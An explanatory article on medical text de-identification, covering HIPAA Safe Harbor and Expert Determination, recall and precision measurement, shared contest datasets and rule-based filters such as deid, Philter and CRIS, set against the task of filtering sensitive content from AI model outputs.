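# What medical de-identification research shows about filtering sensitive AI outputs

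## What does medical de-identification do, and why compare it with filtering AI outputs?

De-identification means removing or replacing the details in a record that show whom it is about. Hospitals do it so that people outside the clinical team, mostly researchers, can study patient records. A database column of names is easy to delete, but notes, letters and discharge summaries are harder to de-identify because a name or date can appear anywhere in a sentence. Hospitals have used software on these documents for about three decades. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, a 2010 review, found 18 publications since 1995 that described such software. Companies that run AI models now use related software to check what a model has written before anyone reads it.

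Here is an invented clinical note:

> Carol Huntington, 67, record no. 4471902, seen 14 March 2023 at Westbrook General by Dr. Amir Osei. Retired lighthouse keeper, lives in Eastmere with her son Peter. Referred for tremor. Genetic test of 2 March rules out Huntington's disease. Blood pressure 128/79. Phone Peter on 555-0142 with the result.

De-identification software can put a generic placeholder wherever it finds an identifier:

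> [PATIENT], 67, record no. [ID], seen [DATE] 2023 at [HOSPITAL] by Dr. [DOCTOR]. Retired lighthouse keeper, lives in [PLACE] with her son [RELATIVE]. Referred for tremor. Genetic test of [DATE] rules out Huntington's disease. Blood pressure 128/79. Phone [RELATIVE] on [PHONE] with the result.

Or it can use surrogates, which are realistic invented values put in place of the real ones:

> Joan Pellew, 67, record no. 8203356, seen 29 May 2023 at Hartfield Memorial by Dr. Lena Marsh. Retired lighthouse keeper, lives in Oakhurst with her son David. Referred for tremor. Genetic test of 17 May rules out Huntington's disease. Blood pressure 128/79. Phone David on 555-0187 with the result.

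The surrogate version takes more care to produce. Both dates have moved by the same 76 days, so a researcher can still see that the test came twelve days before the visit, and the son has the same new name in both places. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification* (Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits, 2007) describes using both practices to prepare hospital records for a public contest. Surrogates also offer some protection when the software misses a real name, because the reader has no way to tell that name from the invented ones around it (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*).

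The software can make two kinds of error. It might leave "Peter" in the text, which is residual leakage and lowers recall, the share of truly sensitive items that a filter catches. Or it might delete "Huntington" from the diagnosis because it is also the patient's surname. This is over-redaction, and it lowers precision, the share of flagged items that are truly sensitive. In this note, it would also remove the main clinical finding.

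### What US law asks for

The Privacy Rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), covers "protected health information" (PHI). The November 2012 *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* from HHS, the US health department, describes PHI as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. Carol Huntington's name and number are PHI in the note above because they are linked to information about her health, but they would not be PHI in a phone book. In research on de-identification software, "PHI" usually means only the identifying details that a filter has to find.

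The current text of the regulation, section 164.514 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a hospital two ways to treat a record as de-identified (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*).

Safe Harbor works from a list. The hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

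- names
- places smaller than a state (the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people)
- every part of a date except the year, and any age over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
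- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs and comparable images
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information, alone or with other information, to identify the patient.

Applied to the invented note, Safe Harbor gives these results:

| Detail in the note | Treatment under Safe Harbor |
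|---|---|
| Carol Huntington, Peter | Must go. Initials would not be acceptable either. |
| 67 | May stay, as only ages over 89 are on the list. |
| 14 March 2023, 2 March | Day and month must go. The year may stay. |
| Eastmere | Must go. |
| 4471902, 555-0142 | Must go. |
| Dr. Amir Osei | May stay. The rule does not require the removal of clinicians' names. |
| Westbrook General | Not on the list by name, but many institutions remove hospitals and clinicians under the last item. |
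| Tremor, Huntington's disease, 128/79 | May stay. |
| Retired lighthouse keeper | May stay, unless it is unique to the patient or the hospital knows it could give the patient away. |

Software can make most of these decisions, at least in principle, but some need more than a list. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which in a medical note could be a date or a ratio. It also describes an intake note containing only the words "Newark, NJ", which might be where the patient lives, last saw a doctor or had a car accident. The phrase may stay because nobody can tell which it is, whereas "Lives in Eastmere" clearly refers to the patient's home.

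The patient's job as a lighthouse keeper is harder to deal with. It remains in both edited versions of the note, as does the patient's age. Each is a quasi-identifier, a detail that identifies no one alone but can do so in combination with others. Many people are 67 and a fair number are retired lighthouse keepers, but perhaps only one 67-year-old retired lighthouse keeper saw a neurologist in a given state in 2023. HHS cites an estimate that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for more than half of US residents. Safe Harbor addresses that combination by shortening the date and the ZIP code. It has no entry for jobs, which are covered only by the catch-all item and the actual-knowledge condition. That condition is fairly weak, because a hospital does not have actual knowledge about its own records just from reading studies of how researchers re-identified patients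 (worked out whom a de-identified record describes).

Expert Determination, the other route, relies on an expert's judgement instead of the list. A person with suitable statistical training must determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. HHS doesn't define "very small" as a number, because the same data can be safer in one setting than in another. For example, voter registration lists can be used to link birth dates to names. When HHS wrote its guidance, these lists were free in North Carolina and cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert could reasonably rate the same release as riskier in North Carolina. Some experts put a time limit on their findings because computing power and public data change. An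 expert who worried that the lighthouse job could identify the patient could shorten it to "retired" or remove it.

Once a record passes by either route, it is legally de-identified, and the Privacy Rule no longer restricts its use or disclosure. HHS describes the remaining risk of re-identification as "not zero". A filter can remove all 18 kinds of identifier without anyone having measured that risk.

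UK and EU law separates de-identified data from anonymous data more sharply. Ford and colleagues explain that de-identified data is still personal data under these laws. Only anonymous data, from which no one is likely to identify a person by any reasonably likely means, falls outside data protection law. The same data may be anonymous for one holder but not for another, according to guidelines from the board of EU data protection authorities (EDPB, 2026).

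### What an output filter has to stop

An output filter is software that checks an AI model's text, and can edit or block it, before it reaches the user. The filter may have to stop three kinds of content.

Personal data is closest to the hospital case. A customer-service assistant that has read one customer's file might put that customer's address into a reply to someone else. Secrets include passwords and access keys. A coding assistant might find one in a configuration file and copy it into a public example. Dangerous instructions are a different kind of content, such as a workable procedure for making a toxin or disabling a power station's controls.

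An address or a password is a span, a continuous stretch of text that a filter can mark and remove while leaving the rest usable. Many access keys have a fixed format, so they look more like medical record numbers than surnames. But a dangerous procedure may contain no sensitive span. Each sentence could come from an ordinary textbook, and the harm comes from having the steps together, in order, with the right quantities. Removing a word or two may not make the procedure any safer, so the filter has to judge the passage as a whole.

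De-identification must always remove the patient's name from a discharge summary. A general-purpose model, however, writes about presidents, novelists and the user's own relatives, so a filter that removed every name would make it useless. Whether a name is sensitive depends on what the text says about the person and who is reading it, much as a phone book entry becomes protected health information only when it appears next to a diagnosis.

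Medical de-identification tools and AI output filters use the same kinds of methods. A rule-based filter uses written patterns and word lists, such as "seven digits after the words *record no.*" or a list of common first names. A learned filter uses a model trained on examples, which can be a small model trained on marked-up notes or a large language model given written instructions. A hybrid filter combines rules with one or more learned models, for instance by using patterns to find telephone numbers and a model to find names.

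### Why the hospital evidence is worth having

De-identification researchers have spent two decades testing different filters on the same clinical notes. Uzuner and colleagues explain that nobody could develop good de-identification software without clinical records, but hospitals could not readily release records until somebody had de-identified them. So they carefully de-identified a set of records once and shared the result.

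The organisers ran the first de-identification contest in 2006 for i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a US research project. The contest used 889 discharge summaries from the hospital group Partners HealthCare. A program first marked the identifiers, then three people went through every record in turn and discussed their disagreements. This produced a gold standard, the human-marked answers used to score a filter. The organisers replaced all real identifiers with surrogates, gave the teams 669 records for training and kept 220 for the test.

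The organisers also made the test harder than real life in some respects. They built many names by shuffling syllables, so that a dictionary would be little help; one hospital became "Valtawnprinceel Community Memorial". They also gave some patients and doctors the names of diseases, treatments and medical tests, to check whether a filter could distinguish people's names from medical terms. But the test was narrow. Every record was a discharge summary from a single hospital group, and the records contained only eight kinds of identifier, including two (doctors and hospitals) that the organisers had added to the legal list. Seven teams took part, and the best systems scored above 98% on F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recall and precision.

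The 2014 contest, run with the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, used records that follow patients over time. *Data Sets*, published by n2c2, which now distributes the contest data, lists 1,304 records describing 296 patients, all chosen for research on heart disease in people with diabetes. With four or five records per patient, small details can accumulate. The organisers aimed to make medical records accessible to more people, and i2b2's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (2014) called the removal of PHI "a very difficult and nuanced task". The organisers gave teams two months with the training records and then two days with the test records, and asked them to stop developing their software as soon as they downloaded the test records.

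In 2016 the contest used about 1,000 psychiatric intake notes, which n2c2's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (2016) describes as the first mental health records released to the research community. It also added a "sight unseen" track, scheduled so that teams received notes on 6 June and returned results by 10 June, a day before the training records came out. A hospital that installs someone else's filter is in a similar position, because the software has never processed notes like that hospital's.

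Those 2016 notes, which de-identification specialists had prepared for release, are no longer available. Heider and Meystre (2024), in *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*, report that the notes stopped being distributed because of privacy concerns, while n2c2 attributes the restriction to "IRB limitations", meaning limits set by a research ethics board. Neither explanation is a report that someone identified a patient.

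Shared test sets let outsiders check a filter's error rate. Heider and Meystre ran six ready-made tools on the notes from all three contests and on a private set from their own university. Average recall for names ranged from 48.8% for deid to 95.9% for CliniDeID. These figures are not directly comparable with the 98% from 2006, which combined recall with precision and came from teams that had trained on matching records. But they show that two published, freely available filters can perform very differently on the same task, a difference a hospital would miss if it saw only one favorable score.

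Medical researchers have also studied what happens after a filter fails. A missed identifier doesn't necessarily reveal who the patient is. Ford and colleagues define re-identification as working out which person the data describes, and note that part of a name or a single date of birth is usually not enough to do this. They also review real attempts to re-identify people in health data and how successful they were. The equivalent for an output filter would be to check whether anyone could do harm with each output it missed.

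It is unclear how much of this carries over to filtering AI outputs. A doctor writing up a clinic visit isn't trying to sneak a name past the filter, but some users of an AI model want what the filter is meant to block, and can rephrase a request as often as they like. Careful readers can also agree on which words in a discharge summary are the patient's name, but they may well disagree on whether a page about growing bacteria is dangerous, which leaves no agreed answer to score a filter against. The question is which of the hospital findings, about what filters catch, what they delete by mistake and what leaks out, still hold for a general-purpose AI model, first when the filter looks for personal data and secrets, and then when it looks for dangerous instructions.

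## How is a filter's success measured?

Researchers usually compare a filter's output with the gold standard and count three things: the sensitive items it caught (true positives, or TP), the sensitive items it missed (false negatives, FN) and the harmless items it flagged (false positives, FP). The standard measures all come from these counts:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
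- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

F2 favors recall over precision. It equals 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP), so one missed identifier counts as much as four false alarms.

Suppose an imaginary filter turns the note about Carol Huntington into this:

> Carol [X], [X], record no. [X], seen [X] 2023 at [X] by Dr. [X]. Retired lighthouse keeper, lives in [X] with her son [X]. Referred for tremor. Genetic test of [X] rules out [X] disease. Blood pressure [X]. Phone Peter on [X] with the result.

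The original note had ten details to remove, including the hospital and the doctor. The filter found at least part of nine. It missed "Peter" in the last sentence, where the word "son" no longer signals that a name follows. It also removed three details it should have kept: the patient's age, the name of the disease and the blood pressure. Recall is therefore 9/10, or 90%, and precision is 9/12, or 75%. F1 is 82% and F2 is 87%.

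### What counts as a catch

The patient's first name is still in the text, so it's debatable whether the filter caught her name. A researcher who accepts any overlap would say yes. One who insists on exact boundaries would count a miss, and would count the flag on "Huntington" as a false alarm. Others count tokens (the small units into which software splits text, here whole words) or single characters. The same output then gets four different sets of scores:

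| Unit counted | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span, any overlap | 9/10 = 90% | 9/12 = 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Span, exact boundary | 8/10 = 80% | 8/12 = 67% | 73% | 77% |
| Token | 13/15 = 87% | 13/16 = 81% | 84% | 86% |
| Character, without spaces | 75/85 = 88% | 75/95 = 79% | 83% | 86% |

Counting any overlap with sensitive text as a catch can hide a leak. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) tested filters on educational dialogue and found in an audit that about 2% of the catches by two off-the-shelf tools were partial. Most of the text left behind was harmless titles such as "Mr.", but one tool removed "555" from a phone number and left the other seven digits.

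Requiring exact boundaries can make a good filter score badly. El Emam and Hou, in *Your Most Valuable Data is Trapped in Text*, describe a filter that removes "Dr. Ana Lee" where the gold standard marks only "Ana Lee". The filter removed the whole name, but exact matching counts a miss and a false alarm. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), an evaluation of an open de-identification engine, avoids exact matching because its two test sets often differed on where an identifier begins and ends. El Emam and Hou also describe a rule that seems better suited to redaction. An identifier counts as caught only if the filter covered all of it, and a flag counts as correct only if it covers nothing outside the identifier. For the Huntington note, this gives 80% recall and 75% precision.

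Token counts can include misses that reveal little. The filter described in *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* (McMurry, Fitch and colleagues, 2013) missed about 2% of the identifying tokens in the discharge summaries from the 2006 contest. More than half of those misses were the word "of" in the name of a hospital.

A filter can also find an identifier but give it the wrong label, such as tagging a hospital as a person. Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, ran a rule-based tool on the 2006 contest data. The tool's recall for quasi-identifiers was 85% when any label counted and 16% when the label had to be right. Wrong labels don't matter if the software just blacks out the text, but they do if it inserts surrogates, because the label determines whether it makes up a person's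 name or a hospital's.

A single score for all identifiers can hide poor performance on one type. Scaiano and colleagues imagine 1,000 documents that all contain a first name, ten of which also contain a last name. A tool that finds 999 of the first names and two of the last names has a pooled recall of 99%, even though it misses eight of the ten last names. Real tools can show similar gaps between common and rare identifiers. In *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, recall was at least 92% for names, addresses and phone numbers but just over 60% for hospitals and early learning centres, which appeared much less often.

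### How many notes come out clean

Removing nine of the ten mentions of a patient's name in a note does little to protect the patient. Scaiano and colleagues therefore propose "all-or-nothing" recall, which gives a document credit only if the filter caught every instance. In their example, 100 documents contain a patient's last name 250 times and the tool finds 230 of these, so ordinary recall is 92%. If the 20 misses are in 20 different documents, all-or-nothing recall is 80%.

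The gap was much larger on the 2006 contest data. The tool found 80% of direct identifiers, such as names and record numbers, but it found all of them in only 19% of documents.

A simple formula shows why this happens. If a note contains n identifiers and the filter catches each one with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that the note comes out clean is r^n. This gives:

| Recall | Clean notes, 10 identifiers each | Clean notes, 50 identifiers each |
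|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Fifty identifiers is a realistic number for some clinical documents. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested filters on hospital discharge summaries that averaged about 59 each. In contrast, the nursing notes used to develop the software in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) originally had about 0.64 identifiers each, so a filter with 96% recall would leave no identifiers in at least 97% of such notes. A recall figure therefore means little without the number of identifiers in a typical document. For this reason, *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) reports recall together with the share of leaking documents. Its long documents held 26 to 30 sensitive values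 on average, and its short texts held about one.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, but real misses tend to cluster. A filter that doesn't recognise a nickname will probably miss it several times in the same note. Sometimes a filter fails on a whole note. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* describes a model that failed to clean 63 emergency department notes properly. For 29 of them, the model returned only a verdict that the note was anonymous.

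Clustered misses can greatly change how many notes come out clean. In 100 notes with 50 identifiers each, a filter with 96% recall misses 200 of the 5,000 identifiers. About 13 notes come out clean if the misses are independent, 96 if all 200 are in the same four notes, and none if every note has two. Scaiano and colleagues compared a formula that assumes independent misses with the actual results on the 2006 data. The formula predicted that 47% of documents would leak at least two quasi-identifiers, but only 37% did.

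So r^n usually underestimates how many notes are clean. But the notes that do leak will leak more than the formula suggests, and several details about one patient are more revealing than the same details spread over several patients. Clustered misses may also be easier to fix, since adding one nickname to a list could prevent dozens of them.

A test is also less informative than its size suggests when misses cluster, because 200 misses in four notes may have only four causes. One patient's notes share names and dates, so Burkin calculates margins of error from repeated random samples of whole patients instead of single identifiers.

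All-or-nothing recall also has a weakness, because it counts a leaked initial as much as a leaked full name. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, 13 of the 71 reports with names still contained part of a name after filtering. Expert reviewers judged that one of the 13 leaks identified someone directly, two did so indirectly, and the other ten would not allow re-identification. Scaiano and colleagues acknowledge that treating every leaked direct identifier as a re-identification is a deliberately cautious assumption, and measuring the actual risk to patients requires different tests.

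### Why precision depends on the text

Precision depends on how common sensitive items are as well as on how good the filter is. Let p be the share of items that are sensitive, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless items that the filter flags. Then:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

A filter's precision depends on how common sensitive items are, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. In a set of 10,000 items where one in ten is sensitive, a filter with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 990 of the 1,000 sensitive items and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 990/1,080, or about 92%. In a set of a million items where one in 10,000 is sensitive, the same filter catches 99 of the 100 sensitive items but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, and its precision falls to about 1%.

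This effect is milder in medical notes. The software that Neamatullah and colleagues built flagged only about 0.2% of harmless words, but its precision was 75% because the nursing notes had so few identifiers. In the discharge summaries that McMurry and colleagues used, about 7.5% of words were identifiers. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the nursing-note software would have had a precision of about 98% on those summaries.

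A hospital therefore can't assume that a published precision figure will hold for its own notes. Recall and the false-alarm rate can also vary between hospitals, but not merely because identifiers are rarer. For filters that look for dangerous instructions in the outputs of general-purpose AI models, the share of outputs containing them is probably closer to one in 10,000 than one in ten, because most users never ask for any.

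### How well people do the same task

Neamatullah and colleagues also measured how well clinicians find identifiers. Three clinicians independently marked up 2,434 nursing notes. The researchers then ran a prototype of their software to find anything the clinicians had overlooked, and a fourth clinician settled the disagreements. These are the clinicians' scores against the final answers:

| Readers | Lowest recall | Mean recall | Highest recall | Mean precision |
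|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 81% | 94% | 98% |
| Two combined | 89% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Three combined | 98% | 98% | 99% | 97% |

On average, a second reader added 13 percentage points of recall and a third added four, which cut the share of missed identifiers from 19% to 6% and then to 2%. If each reader had missed a random 19%, two readers together would have missed less than 4% and three less than 1%. People also seem to miss the same identifiers as one another, presumably because some are hard for anyone to spot.

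*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result for a single clinician, with 98.6% recall and 96.7% precision on radiology and pathology records from a group of UK hospitals. Every disagreement between the clinicians was an oversight, and nobody disputed that a word was an identifier once someone pointed it out.

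Part of the improvement may come from the records, where 3.65% of the words were identifiers, compared with roughly 0.5% in the nursing notes. Readers may stay more alert when they find identifiers often. But Kuo and colleagues also used an easier test. They treated the most senior clinician's marks as correct, so a name that both clinicians overlooked did not count against either of them. "As good as a human" could therefore mean a recall of 81% or nearly 99%, depending on the human, the notes and how the correct answers were decided.

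### What a flawed gold standard does to the score

People overlook identifiers, so most gold standards are probably incomplete. Suppose a set of notes contains 1,000 identifiers, of which the annotators marked 950. A filter finds 940 of the marked ones and 40 of the 50 unmarked ones, and it flags 20 harmless words. Its true recall and precision are both 98%. But measured against the gold standard, its recall is 940/950, or 98.9%, and its precision is 940/1,000, or 94%, because the 40 unmarked identifiers it found count as false alarms and the 10 it missed aren't counted at all.

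Human annotators do miss identifiers. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models* used a test set of 3,000 notes, of which annotators had marked 2,066 as free of identifying details. The language models found identifiers in 65 of those 2,066. Researchers at Texas Children's Hospital also found identifiers missing from their gold standard. Such counts are minimums, because they leave out any identifier that both the annotators and the models missed.

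The problem also affects one of the best-known recall figures in the field. Neamatullah and colleagues tested their software on a second set of 1,836 nursing notes that nobody had fully marked up. Fourteen reviewers searched the filtered notes for identifiers the software had missed, with a financial reward for whoever found the most, and they found 27 per 100,000 words. Based on the first set of notes, the researchers expected the unfiltered text to contain about 474 identifiers per 100,000 words, so they estimated recall at 94.3%. But each reviewer had a separate batch of about 130 notes, so it seems that most notes had only one reviewer. If these reviewers missed identifiers at the same rate as the average clinician in the first set, the software had actually missed about 33 per 100,000 words, and its recall was closer to 93%.

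More readers help, but they are expensive. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) recommends a cheaper check, in which people review a sample of the cases where the filter and the gold standard disagree. This shows how many of the supposed false alarms are real identifiers, but it can't reveal an identifier that both the filter and the gold standard missed.

Two careful annotators may choose different quasi-identifiers to remove, and either choice might protect the person. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) therefore keeps every annotator's answers and averages the scores over them, so missing something that all the annotators marked lowers a filter's score more than missing something that only one marked. It also scores direct identifiers separately from quasi-identifiers, because a single leaked full name can reveal who the person is.

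### Why researchers favour recall, and what they can lose

The usual argument for putting recall first is that a missed name might expose a patient, whereas a wrongly deleted word often makes little difference. The nursing notes partly support this. About 38% of the false alarms that Neamatullah and colleagues found were numbers, mostly measurements that researchers could find elsewhere in the same database. Many others were misspelled words, such as "hass" for "has".

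McMurry and colleagues tuned their software for recall because the ethics board overseeing their work told them it was the most important measure for patient privacy. The software reached 98% recall with 62% precision. Against the seven teams in the 2006 contest, it would have ranked first on recall and last on precision.

One study reported an F1 of 76% and an F10 of 98%. F10 works like F2 but gives one miss the weight of 100 false alarms, so precision hardly affects it. If the study's precision had been 31% instead of 62%, F10 would still have been about 96%. A weighted score is only useful if the weight reflects how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and it's hard to justify 100 rather than 20 without knowing what the notes are for.

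Recall alone is also easy to maximise, because a filter that deletes the entire note scores 100%. In 2024 tests by Kuo and colleagues, a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, came fairly close to this. It caught 99.0% of identifying words, but only about one in thirteen of the words it flagged was an identifier, and it removed diagnoses and symptoms along with the names. More recent systems still trade precision for recall, but their precision is much higher. Burkin tested two versions of one system on nursing notes in 2026. The version tuned for recall found 98.9% of identifiers with a precision of about 54%, and the version tuned for precision found 96.5% with a precision of 83%.

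Low precision does not always come with high recall. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a study of how de-identification affects clinical content, the widely used tool Presidio had a recall of 76% and a precision of 17%. It correctly flagged 5,508 tokens and wrongly flagged 26,544, about 18% of the harmless text. A modified version roughly halved the false alarms, but recall fell to 69%.

The same study points out that precision treats all wrongly removed words alike. Losing "hass" does no harm, but a researcher who reads "rules out [X] disease" can't tell which disease was ruled out. Alongside precision, Burkin reports the share of harmless text removed, which better measures how much is lost but doesn't show whether the lost words mattered.

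*Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of a de-identification engine for Greek clinical notes, addresses this more directly. It lists clinical details that must survive, including diagnoses, drugs, laboratory values and diseases named after people, and measures over-redaction as the share of these that the software destroys or alters. It reports that figure alongside recall (the proportion of identifiers caught) and the share of notes with at least one identifier left.

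## How do rule-based filters work, and where do they fail?

Suppose a rule-based filter has to clean this sentence from a later note about Carol Huntington:

> On 14 March at Westbrook General, Dr. Osei told Carol Huntington and her son Peter that she does not have Huntington's disease, scored her tremor 3/10 and will phone Peter on 555-0142.

In 2008, Neamatullah and colleagues published deid, a program that filters nursing notes. Its rules show roughly how such a filter would handle the sentence.

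Numbers are the easiest part. One pattern matches a day followed by the name of a month, which catches "14 March". Another matches three digits, a hyphen and four more digits (`\d{3}-\d{4}` in code), which catches the phone number. Some clinical measurements have the same form, so deid ignores a match that follows a term such as "tidal volume" (the amount of air in a breath). The tremor score is harder because "3/10" could also be a date, and the filter will probably delete it unless someone has written a rule for scores.

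To find names, deid checks each word against lists of US census names, ordinary English words and medical terms. If a name is only on the census lists, deid removes it everywhere. If it is also an ordinary word or a medical term, deid treats it as ambiguous and checks the words around it. "Carol" is also a song and "Huntington" is also a disease, but deid removes an ambiguous first name followed by an ambiguous last name, so it removes both. "Will" is ambiguous too, but it should stay because no name or title is next to it.

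"Osei" may not be on any list, but it follows "Dr.", and deid treats an uncommon word after a title as a name. It does the same after words such as "son", "wife" and "nurse", so it removes the first "Peter". The second "Peter" has no such cue. To catch repeats, deid keeps a list of the names it has found in each patient's notes and scans the note again for them.

Detecting place names depends more on local knowledge. A pattern can match words such as "hospital" or "clinic", but "Westbrook General" contains neither, so the filter needs a list of hospitals in the area.

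The second scan for names also creates a problem. "Huntington" is now on Carol's list, so the filter would delete it from "Huntington's disease" as well. To prevent this, the filter needs a list of eponyms (medical terms named after people), and that list has to override the other rules. If everything works, the result is:

> On [DATE] at [HOSPITAL], Dr. [NAME] told [NAME] and her son [NAME] that she does not have Huntington's disease, scored her tremor 3/10 and will phone [NAME] on [PHONE].

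On the nursing notes used to develop it, deid had a recall of 96.7% and a precision of 74.9%. The notes contained 1,779 identifiers. To make the test harder, the researchers had added some of these identifiers, as well as phrases such as "Wilson's disease". But they had also tuned the rules on these notes and given deid the names of the patients, clinicians, local towns and local hospitals.

Without those local lists, recall fell to 83.4%. Most of the loss was in place names, where recall dropped from 97% to 37%. Staff often wrote a hospital's name as initials, such as "GH", which a general pattern can't recognise. Recall for the full names of patients, relatives and clinicians stayed above 97%, because the notes usually introduced people with a title or a word such as "daughter".

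The rules for ambiguous names also caused false alarms. Nurses wrote "PERL, MAE" to mean that a patient's pupils reacted to light and that the patient could move all limbs. Perl and Mae are both possible names, so deid removed them as a pair, deleting the result of a neurological examination.

### Removing what is listed, or keeping only what is safe

By default, deid keeps a word unless a rule marks it for removal, so an unusual name with no title in front of it may stay in the text. A filter can instead delete every word that isn't on a list of safe words. This removes the unusual name, but it also removes new drug names and misspelled symptoms.

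Neamatullah and colleagues describe an early filter of this kind by Berman. It kept only very common words and terms from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies, and its output was so full of asterisks that it was hard to read. A later version kept about 200,000 approved word pairs, which made the text more readable but still blocked a lot of useful material.

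Published medical writing is one source of safe words, since journals don't print patients' names. McMurry and colleagues counted how often words appeared in 10,000 journal articles and used the counts to train a filter. But many words can be either harmless or identifying, depending on how they're used. Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, found 16,095 names in US government lists that were also common English words or medical terms. If "walker" is on the safe list because patients use walkers, the filter may leave Mrs. Walker's name in her notes.

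Philter, the filter they built at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), uses both kinds of list:

1. It marks phrases as safe if they match one of 133 patterns, such as the pattern for a dose like "50 mg".
2. It marks text for removal if it matches one of 171 other patterns, including those for email addresses, phone numbers and postal codes.
3. It labels each word's part of speech. "White" is an adjective in "White fluid" but a proper noun in "John White".
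4. It marks a word for removal if the word is on a list of first or last names and has the label "proper noun". It then checks the neighbouring words for other parts of the name.
5. It compares words that have no mark yet with a list of about 195,000 medical terms and common English words, and marks the matches as safe.
6. It looks for initials next to the names it has found.
7. It deletes everything that it has not marked as safe.

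The third step uses a statistical model, so Philter is not purely rule-based, but that model only labels grammar. The last step offers some protection against misspellings, because a misspelled surname is unlikely to be on the safe list.

Norgeot and colleagues randomly chose 4,500 notes from more than 70 million at UCSF. They developed Philter on 2,500 of them and tested it on the other 2,000, as well as on the 514 test notes from the 2014 i2b2 contest. They also ran deid and Scrubber, a tool from the US National Library of Medicine:

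| Tool | Recall, UCSF | Precision, UCSF | Recall, i2b2 | Precision, i2b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philter | 99.5% | 78.3% | 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Scrubber | 95.3% | 79.2% | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| deid | 85.1% | 90.6% | 69.8% | 89.5% |

Philter's i2b2 result is impressive because the developers built its rules on notes from a different hospital system. But before the test, they relabelled lone years, seasons, days of the week, country names and ages under 90 as safe in the i2b2 gold standard, to match Safe Harbor more closely. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but the 99.9% is not directly comparable with scores based on the original labels. Comparing Philter with deid may also be a little unfair to deid, since its public version comes without the lists of patients' and doctors' names from its original hospital.

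In the UCSF test notes, Philter missed only six words from the names of patients or their relatives. All six came from one patient's six-word name, which appeared twice in the same note, with three words missed each time. Most of Philter's false alarms came from its part-of-speech labelling, which often wrongly tagged capitalised words at the start of a sentence, or words in all-capitals passages, as proper nouns.

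### Looking up what the hospital already knows

A hospital has its patients' names on file, so a filter can search for them directly. *Development and evaluation of an open source software tool for deidentification* (Beckwith, Mahaadevan and colleagues, 2006) describes a filter for pathology reports that searches for the patient's known name and record number before applying general patterns. According to *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, the commercial program De-ID takes the patient's name from the top of a report and looks for it in the rest of the text.

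The Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS) in London relies almost entirely on this kind of lookup. It gives researchers access to de-identified records from South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust with more than 200,000 patients on file. *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register* (Fernandes, Cloete and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. For each patient, the software collects the names, addresses, phone numbers, birth date and other identifiers that staff have entered in dedicated fields. It then generates other ways to write them, such as "20.8.87" and "20th Aug 1987" for 20/08/1987. It searches the patient's notes for all of these and replaces each match with "ZZZZZ", or with "QQQQQ" if the detail belongs to a relative or other close contact.

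This avoids much of the trouble with ambiguous words, because "mark" can stay in the notes of anyone not named Mark. In the notes of someone who is named Mark, though, "9 mark out of 30" still becomes "9 ZZZZZ out of 30".

Fernandes and colleagues report that, in a test on 500 notes, CRIS correctly masked 3,573 identifiers and missed 89, for a recall of 97.6% and a precision of 98.8%. None of the 89 had an exact match on file, because 63 were misspelled and 26, including nicknames, had never been entered. In a second test, of only first and last names in 20 notes, CRIS made no false alarms but its recall was 88.5%. With so few notes, a few repeated misspellings could change the recall substantially.

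A similar British system shows how much measured recall depends on which identifiers the researchers count. Cardinal (2017), in *Clinical records anonymisation and text extraction (CRATE)*, tested a lookup filter with three settings on about 50,000 words. Recall was at least 99.9% for identifiers that the database already held, but only 90% to 92% for all identifiers in the text. Better matching can't do much about the remaining 8% to 10%, because the filter has nothing to match them against.

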